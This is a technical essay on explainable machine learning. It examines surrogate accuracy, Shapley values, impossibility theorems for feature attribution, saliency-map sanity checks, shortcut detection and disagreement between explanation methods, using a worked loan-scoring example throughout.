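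Koriche and Bounia look for a short list of features that works for the whole model. They score a list by the probability that two random inputs with the same values for those features get the same output. For the lender, income and record together score 1, income alone scores 0.75, and home alone scores 0.625, the same as an empty list. Their algorithm only needs to run the black box. It finds a list whose score is within a given margin of the best possible, with a given probability, and the user chooses both. The running time grows moderately with the number of features in the model but steeply with the length of the list. The guarantee assumes that features vary independently, which is rarely true of loan applicants.

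Verified explanations have recently become feasible for larger neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) covers image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons. For networks with tens of millions of parameters, explaining each image still takes about an hour, even when the networks were trained to be easy to verify. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of its kind for a ResNet, a common image network design, on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection, where exact methods are intractable. The method uses conservative bounds on the network's outputs, so its explanations may include more features than they need, and it measures how large that excess could be.

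Some of the progress comes from weakening the guarantee. Marques-Silva describes distance-restricted explanations, which are exactly true, but only for inputs within a set distance of the original. Researchers can find these explanations with existing tools that test whether small changes to an input can fool a network.

Another way to reduce the computation is to restrict the model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that add up the outputs of small parts, each taking a single feature as input. The number of checks then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and each check involves one small part. According to the paper, such checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. This partly supports Rudin, since exact explanations take the least computation for models that are already easier to read.

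A counterfactual explanation is usually short because it mentions only what changes. It also takes much less computation to verify, since running the model once on the altered input is enough. That run does not prove that the change is the smallest possible, which would require ruling out every closer input.

Rudin mainly questions whether counterfactuals are useful. A refused loan applicant might qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the lender does not know which she would find easier. Rudin describes such a change as sufficient but not necessary for a different decision, so she accepts that a counterfactual can be true.

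Exact Shapley values are easier to misread. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg, Lee and others, calculates the values exactly, in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves in each, and the square of their depth. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the values, as a first step towards calculating them exactly. If the lower bound for income is above the upper bound for home, a user knows that income has the larger value without knowing either value exactly. The explanation has one number per feature, so it is long for a model with hundreds of features.

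Even an exact Shapley value measures only a feature's average contribution. Marques-Silva demonstrates the danger with a small three-feature tree. When the first feature is 1, the output is always 1/2. When it is 0, the output is 0, 9/4 or 9/2, depending on the other two. For an input whose first feature is 1, that feature alone is therefore enough to determine the output. Yet in his example its exact Shapley value is 0, because its positive and negative contributions cancel, while the two irrelevant features get −0.0625 and −0.25. These values are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the first feature did not matter.

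### Surrogates that are right 90% of the time

Rudin's second argument is about how much error people can accept. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people cannot trust them, and so cannot trust the black box either.

An inaccurate surrogate gives people no new reason to trust the black box, but it does not follow that they should trust it less. The surrogate's errors do not make the black box less reliable, and people may have other good reasons to trust it, such as a long record of correct predictions.

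How far users can trust explanations with a 10% error rate depends on whether they can tell which ones are wrong. The lender's global surrogate matches 7 of the 8 decisions, or 87.5%. Someone who knows only that figure has to doubt the surrogate's answer for every applicant. But the surrogate is wrong only for applicants with an income and a clean record but no home. The 87.5% figure also holds only if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If half of the real applicants were the kind the surrogate gets wrong, agreement would fall to 50%.

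Suppose the user also knows that the surrogate's score is always within 0.75 points of the true score. Approval requires 3 points, so the user can work out which of the surrogate's answers must match the model's.

| Applicant has | Surrogate's score | Range for the true score | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.75 | −1.5 to 0 | declined |
| income | 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 | declined |
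| record | 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 | declined |
| income, record | 2.25 | 1.5 to 3 | uncertain |
| home | 1.25 | 0.5 to 2 | declined |
| income, home | 2.75 | 2 to 3.5 | uncertain |
| record, home | 2.75 | 2 to 3.5 | uncertain |
| income, record, home | 4.25 | 3.5 to 5 | approved |

The surrogate settles five cases, all correctly, and its one error is among the three uncertain cases. For those three, the user can run the lender's model or ask the lender.

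The bound makes the surrogate's answers safer to use, but the surrogate can still give a wrong reason for a decision that matches the black box's, and comparing decisions cannot reveal this. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when people measure agreement on outputs and then rely on the surrogate's reasons.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) set a similar condition in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They argued that to trust an approximation, a person must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know it is good enough for much everyday work but fails when they need high precision at very large or very small scales. Mittelstadt and his coauthors complained that researchers who build explanation methods generally avoided testing their approximations for such limits.

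The easiest such test is to compare the surrogate with the black box on random inputs. If they agree on all of 300 inputs, the surrogate's error rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 1%, since a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Testing groups separately also shows where the surrogate fails. In the lender's case, the surrogate disagrees with the black box on one in four applicants without a home and on none of the homeowners.

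A worst-case bound like the 0.75 points is much harder to obtain for a large model. Rao describes one way to guarantee such a bound for any function whose output changes at a limited rate. The analyst divides the range of each feature into intervals and stores one output for each combination. With ten intervals per feature, three features require 1,000 stored outputs and 20 features require 10²⁰, far more than anyone could read. A particular function may need far fewer, and Rao also finds that an explanation limited to one region can be much simpler and still accurate there.

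The argument that post hoc explanations must be wrong holds only for certain surrogates. A surrogate that covers every input and is simpler than any exact description of the black box's behaviour will give a wrong output somewhere. Sufficient reasons and verified counterfactuals need not contain any errors, although they leave most of the model undescribed. So logic alone cannot make the case against post hoc explanation. Critics must also show that the explanations people use are often false or misleading, and that users cannot tell when.

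## What feature attributions can fail to reveal

A Shapley value can be exactly right and still not answer the reader's question. Suppose the applicant with all three features wants to know whether she would still get the loan if she lost her steady income. Compare the lender's formula with a simpler one:

score = 1.5 × income + 1.5 × record + 2 × home

Both formulas give her a score of 5. With "no" answers as the baseline, both give her Shapley values of 1.5 for income, 1.5 for record and 2 for home, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers. If she loses her income, her score under the lender's formula falls to 2 and the lender declines her. Under the simpler formula it falls to 3.5, which is enough for approval. Her attributions are the same under both formulas, so she can't tell from them whether losing her income would lead to a denial.

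### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that meets two conditions. Here f is the model, x is the input, φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, and X′ is a random draw from the baseline.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, so Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X′)].
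- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Together with completeness, this means that φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(X′ⱼ)].

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which must include functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Finally, the user must be asking what happens when a feature moves a limited distance from its present value, and the baseline must include values beyond that distance.

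Suppose the user has to choose between two answers, A ("a slightly higher value would raise the output") and B ("it would not"), and bases the choice on the attributions. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability that she answers A among all the models for which A is true, and specificity the lowest probability that she answers B among all the models for which B is true. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

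Someone who ignores the attributions and answers A with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which also add up to 1. In this sense, using the attributions may be no better than guessing.

The one-variable network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize gradients shows why. Its output levels off at 1 once the input reaches 1. At an input of 2, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1. A second network, whose output rises steadily by 0.5 per unit, also reaches 1 at an input of 2 and gets the same attribution. So does a third, whose output climbs to 2 at an input of 1 and then falls by 1 per unit. A slightly higher input would leave the first network's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's, but a user who sees only the attribution has to make the same prediction for all three.

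An attribution of zero is no safer, as Marques-Silva's three-feature tree showed.

The theorem applies to features that vary continuously, so the lender's yes/no questions illustrate it but are not an instance of it. It is also a worst-case result. It shows that attributions come with no guarantee unless the user knows something more about the model, but not how often they mislead people about the models that engineers actually train. In a linear model, for example, each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so a user who knows the model is linear can work out the effect of any change.

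The theorem does not cover gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients do distinguish the two loan formulas, since the gradient for income is 3 under the lender's formula and 1.5 under the simpler one. They give the right answer for small enough changes, but they too can fail for larger ones.

Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, but satisfying them does not settle the questions people ask. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

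Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. The applicant's question can be answered by running the model once with her income set to "no".

An attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead about disease, as with the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients fully dressed, and a model subtracts the weight of their clothes to get their body weight. The clothes' weight has no connection with disease, but the model uses it to correct the measured weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors. A doctor who relied on these explanations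 could wrongly conclude that heavy clothing is related to disease.

### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

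They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When the weights were randomized, plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines in an image without using any model.

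Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But when the ranking also took account of each attribution's sign, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so a pixel that is black in both gets zero from any network, trained or not.

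Two replies weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the objects from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, while the maps from a random network covered both pictures. Plain gradients did equally well, so on these tasks the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

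Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation check, since its maps never resemble each other. They also argued that randomising the upper layers should change a faithful map only to a limited extent. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, random weights above them can't make the output depend on it, so the patch should get a low attribution before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

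These objections limit what the check can show. If randomisation changes what a network does but the map stays the same, the map cannot help find faults in that network. A map that does change may still be wrong, and one check on one task is not enough to rank methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these criticisms and uses the check as a complementary diagnostic.

In recent retests, the result still depends on how researchers compare the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomised two image networks and found that the LIME and Kernel SHAP maps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals in local edge structure, although the pixel rankings had little in common. Both methods divide the image into patches before they query the model, so the patch outlines come from the image. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network that produces its own importance map. After randomisation,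 the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old one, where 1 means identical up to scale. Yet the overlap between the most important tenth of each map was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Of the methods in that test, integrated gradients changed the most.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues caught a text classifier relying on message headers, and people often cite such successes as a reason to use attributions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attributions work when the user doesn't know what to look for. In sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they planted a shortcut in only one class of images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images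 of children who had not reached puberty.

They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if no shortcut switched more than 10%. They then scored how similar the attribution maps were. On this scale, identical maps score 1 and two unrelated natural images score less than 0.005.

For the faulty hand X-ray model, each map was compared with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.65 to 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. So the methods pointed to the tag when it was in the picture, but they also did so for the sound model, which ignored the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The plain gradient matched the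 ideal map slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the hand X-ray maps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation, which supports the view that a user of that method would notice nothing. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the study's scale. But a user who sees only one model can't make this comparison, and two sound models might differ as much. In *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that read heart traces, attribution maps from networks trained on the same data with different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52.

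The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad attributions, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

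| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about possible shortcuts and also given TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut if the user inspects images that contain it and computes the attributions for the class associated with it. They tested only image models, and words like "Posting" may be easier to notice than a blur.

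*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) responds differently, by no longer judging maps one at a time. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings from three models. This provides the missing comparison, but it requires training the other models.

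All these studies assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but a developer can make some attribution methods hide a feature that the model relies on.

### The call for foundations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that such problems arise because researchers have invented methods before settling what an explanation is for or how to tell when it has failed. The group, which includes Rudin, still prefers interpretable models where they are feasible, but accepts that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for many modern models, including large language models.

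The authors had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what explainability means, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the authors checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

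They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. More had chosen a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 76% found the methods at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

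A foundation, in the paper's sense, starts with a claim about what a particular kind of user should learn from the explanation, defined precisely enough that an experiment could prove it false. It need not be a theorem about an existing method. Researchers then need a test of faithfulness that fits the claim, and evidence that the explanation helps real users with a real task. Automated scores can replace user studies only after someone has shown that they predict success at the task. The paper's main good example is the counterfactual explanation, because "the smallest change that would alter this output" is a definite target. Its bad example is research that extracts "concepts" from a network without defining the term.

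One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error, long before there was much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their methods improving because predictions became more accurate, while explainability has no comparable measure. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, his own account of the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge on which everyone agreed that a better score meant progress. But a single benchmark fits poorly with the position paper, which rejects a universal test because users and tasks differ so much.

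*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* suggests treating an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function, much as an average is a statistic of a set of incomes. The average income can be exactly right without showing how many people are poor. Shapley values fit this description well because they average over many comparisons, while the loan applicant is asking about a single comparison that the average does not preserve.

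## Disagreement between explanation methods and what it shows

Data scientists who doubt an attribution routinely compute another one with a different method and compare the two. The second method often ranks different features highest. This disagreement proves an error in at least one method only if both are meant to measure the same thing, and people seldom check whether they are.

### How often methods disagree

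The best-known evidence comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

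The 25 interviewees typically looked at the five to ten features with the largest attributions. Most counted it as a disagreement if two explanations listed different top features (21 people), gave a feature opposite signs (19), put the top features in a different order (18), or reversed the order of two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score (16). Almost nobody compared the attribution values, and 24 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

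Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to the lender's applicant with all three features. One explanation lists how far her score falls without each feature: 3 for income, 3 for record and 2 for home. The other lists her Shapley values in the same order, with "no" answers as the baseline: 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The first four measures use only the top k features. Here k is 2, and tied features share a rank.

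| Measure | Definition | Lender's applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features (1 = same order, −1 = reversed) | −1 |
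| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order | 0.33 |

They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. They used two tabular datasets about people, ProPublica's COMPAS data (7 features) and a German credit dataset (20 features). They trained four models on each: a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones), and a small neural network. They also explained one network that sorts news sentences by topic and another that classifies photographs.

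For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for those defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

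Some of the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, and they treated feature agreement below 0.75 as a real disagreement. Two random rankings would score 0.71 on average, and two opposite rankings would still score 0.6, so methods with little in common can have fairly high feature agreement. Rank agreement is more informative because random rankings would average only 0.14.

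In a second study, 25 people, about half of whom had also taken part in the interviews, looked at five pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

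Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because explanations are most useful when a model does something unexpected. A user who rejected LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier because "Posting" has nothing to do with religion would have missed the fault it revealed.

Fourteen of the participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

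### When a conflict means that something is false

When two explanations of the same prediction disagree, we can infer that at least one is false if they really contradict each other, since contradictory statements cannot both be true.

The two explanations of the lender's applicant measure different things. The figures 3, 3 and 2 are the points she would lose if each feature alone were removed. The figures 1.5, 1.5 and 2 are the points each feature adds on average, over every order in which she could have acquired the three. Home ranks last by points lost and first by average points added, and neither method has made an error.

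Even explanations with opposite signs don't necessarily contradict each other. One of the interviewees saw "a clear disagreement" when a bankruptcy contributed positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another. But under the simpler loan formula, 1.5 × income + 1.5 × record + 2 × home, both signs can be right for an applicant with no steady income. The gradient for income is +1.5, because an income would raise her score. If half of all applicants have an income and the baseline is the average applicant, her SHAP value for income is −0.75, because the lack of one puts her below average.

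Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may struggle more to find "the true explanation" on complex models, and so produce "differently false" ones. This assumes that each prediction has a single true attribution, but the lending example shows that a prediction can have several.

Disagreement does support a weaker conclusion, that at most one of two different rankings can correctly answer a given question. If the applicant wants to know how much losing each feature would hurt her application, the Shapley ranking is the wrong answer, even though every Shapley value is correct. Anyone who reads all attributions as measures of "importance", without specifying for what, will get conflicting answers and have no way to choose between them.

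### Where the differences come from

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced many of these conflicts to one cause. They showed that eight popular methods all do what LIME was designed to do, which is to fit a simple model to the black box near one input. Each method picks the linear model g that minimises

the average of loss(f, g) over altered versions of the input

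where f is the black box. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and in whether the loss compares the two models' outputs or their gradients.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | tiny random changes to all features | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | larger random changes to all features | gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features | the same as SmoothGrad | outputs |
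| Gradient × input | shrinks the whole input very slightly | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | shrinks the whole input by any factor down to zero | gradients |
| LIME | removes random features, with most weight on variants close to the original | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | removes random features, with Shapley's weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | tests features one at a time | outputs |

The table explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, because the methods in each pair differ only in the size of the neighbourhood. Plain gradients and gradient × input consistently disagreed. Gradient × input also depends on each feature's value, so the two can rank features differently even when the model is linear.

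The size of the neighbourhood alone can produce the lender's conflict. A linear model fitted very close to the applicant has coefficients of 3, 3 and 2, while one fitted to all eight applicants with equal weight has coefficients of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

d = min over g of [ max over x of loss(f(x), g(x)) ]

The quantity d is the smallest maximum error that any linear model can achieve. The theorem states that however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its maximum error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its error must reach d for some input, and its maximum error is therefore at least d in any neighbourhood that contains this input.

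For the lender, d is 0.75 points, so no choice of coefficients can bring the largest error below 0.75. The explanation with coefficients 3, 3 and 2 is exact in the applicant's neighbourhood but is off by 3 points for some people outside it. Which method is best therefore depends on which applicants the explanation should cover. The theorem does not show that an explanation is wrong in the neighbourhood the user cares about, and it sets no limit on accuracy when the model is linear, because d is then zero.

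Explanations can also disagree because they use different baselines. In the lender example, home went from the largest contribution to the smallest when the baseline changed from a "no" to the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to an average could reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

Methods also differ in how they treat correlated features. Suppose again that people have a phone contract if and only if they have a clean record, and that the lender never asks about phones. All other combinations of answers are equally common. Some methods fill in an absent feature without regard to the features that are present. The applicant's SHAP values are then 1.125 for income, 1.125 for record, 1 for home and 0 for the phone contract. Others average only over people who match the applicant on the features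 that are present. A phone contract then implies a clean record, so the two features share the credit. The values become 1.25 for income, 0.5 for record, 1 for home and 0.5 for the phone contract.

Both sets of values add up to 3.25, and both are correct. The first describes what the lender's formula responds to, and the second describes what each fact about the applicant reveals about her score. If the user wants to know what the lender uses, the second set will mislead them about phones. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that when two features are perfectly correlated, the two treatments can give values that differ by any factor. They conclude that "the Shapley value" of a feature is not a definite quantity until the researcher specifies the treatment.

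Interactions between features, such as the lender's income-and-record term, also matter. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of handling them. A pure effect is what a feature adds to the baseline on its own. A full effect is what disappears when the feature is removed from the complete input. A partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits joint effects among the features involved. For the lender's applicant and a baseline of "no", the three effects are as follows.

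| Feature | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Record | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Home | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Home does not interact with any other feature, so all three methods agree about it. Herbinger and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If two explanations treat absent features the same way and differ only in how they handle interactions, their attributions for a feature differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it.

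Sampling error, by contrast, makes an explanation wrong by its own standard. If two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same input rank the features differently because they drew different samples, at least one ranking is wrong, since both runs estimate the same quantities. Krishna and colleagues used samples large enough that adding more barely changed the explanations, or far larger than earlier work recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement they found. It may explain more in everyday use. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME software does not set aside any altered inputs to test the fit, so the linear model may fit chance patterns in a small sample.

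### Deciding whether a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for someone whose methods conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of correlated features.
3. Estimate the approximation error of each method by comparing it with a much larger run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three points.

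Many reported conflicts are between methods that compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey give the example of plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, which differ so much in what they compute that it would be strange if they agreed.

The protocol is useful but incomplete, as the case of the lender's applicant shows. The two explanations (3, 3, 2 and 1.5, 1.5, 2) explain the same score with the same three features, use the same baseline, and involve no approximation. They pass every check, so the protocol would label their conflict substantive even though both are correct. It needs another check on how the methods handle interactions between features.

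Sarpong and Commey also argue more broadly that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a treatment of absent features, a path from baseline to input, and a set of altered inputs. Otherwise, they argue, it reflects those choices and not the model. This principle covers the lender's case, because the two explanations use different sets of altered applicants, but it is too strong. A disagreement can reveal something true about the model when the user knows which single choice differs between the two methods. In the lender's case, the full effect of income is 3 and its pure effect is 0, and the gap is exactly the 3 points that the lender gives for income and record together. If the lender's model had no such term, there would be no gap.

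Herbinger and colleagues use this in their algorithm, GRANITE, which divides the possible inputs into regions, as a decision tree does, and chooses the divisions that most reduce the disagreement between two methods. For the lender, one division is enough. The score is 3 × income + 2 × home for people with a clean record and 2 × home for everyone else. Neither formula contains an interaction, so pure, partial and full effects agree within each group.

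One test of the algorithm used hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, predicted from ten features of the time and weather. For a boosted-tree model, dividing the data once left 30% of the original disagreement between full and pure effects. Two levels of division left 12%, and three levels, which allow up to eight regions, left 4%. Much of the disagreement had come from the hour of the day, since rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Disagreement due to correlated features fell to 11% after three levels.

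The algorithm changed neither the model nor the methods, so these results suggest that most of the disagreement came from using one number to describe several different model behaviors. However, when a feature's effect changes gradually, the algorithm may need many regions, which makes the explanation hard to read. Splitting the data into regions can also hide a feature. Everyone in the lender's first region has a clean record, so an attribution that compares people only within that region gives the record a value of zero. Splitting by income would work equally well but would hide income instead.

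### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In all these cases, several methods explain one model, but a different problem arises when one method explains several models that predict about equally well (a Rashomon set).

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied this on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, three times each with different random seeds. The tree-based models averaged about 82% accuracy on the test cases, and the logistic regressions 79%. For the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values for each model and compared the feature rankings for every pair of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

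One study compared how pairs of models ranked the importance of features. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. On 20 of the datasets, 77% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. Among COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high risk, the largest factor was prior convictions for one tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

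On an income dataset, sex was among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model. An auditor looking for discrimination would flag the logistic regression and pass the tree-based model, although both made identical predictions about the people in the comparison.

Thackshanaramana describes such models as "prediction-equivalent", but they are not equivalent in general. All five made the same prediction for only 68% of test cases, and even in those cases they may have given different scores. Shapley values depend on a model's outputs for many altered inputs. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same exact Shapley values when computed from the same baseline.

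The narrow local surrogate, for example, matches all of the lender's decisions but not all of its scores. For the applicant with all three features, the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2 under the surrogate and 1.5, 1.5 and 2 under the lender's own formula. Each set is correct for its own model, so the two don't contradict each other.

The size of the gap between trees and linear models is also uncertain. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regressions, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method. The gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when the comparison was repeated on five datasets with LIME for every model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike, but the figures are also consistent with part of the original gap coming from the use of two SHAP methods.

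Another experiment seems to provide weaker evidence than the study suggests. The study reports a correlation of 1.000 between models of the same class and 0.37 between classes. But the same-class models came from rerunning one algorithm with a different random seed, which may have produced the same model twice. Different tree-based algorithms agreed much less closely. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks also agreed much less closely (0.55), and hardly more than networks did with trees (0.51).

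How much these differences matter depends on what the explanation is meant to show. An applicant who asks why a lender refused her needs an explanation of that lender's model, even if another accurate model would have relied on other factors. But a doctor who wants to know which symptoms signal a disease has a problem if two equally accurate models rely on different symptoms, because their accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one account of the disease.

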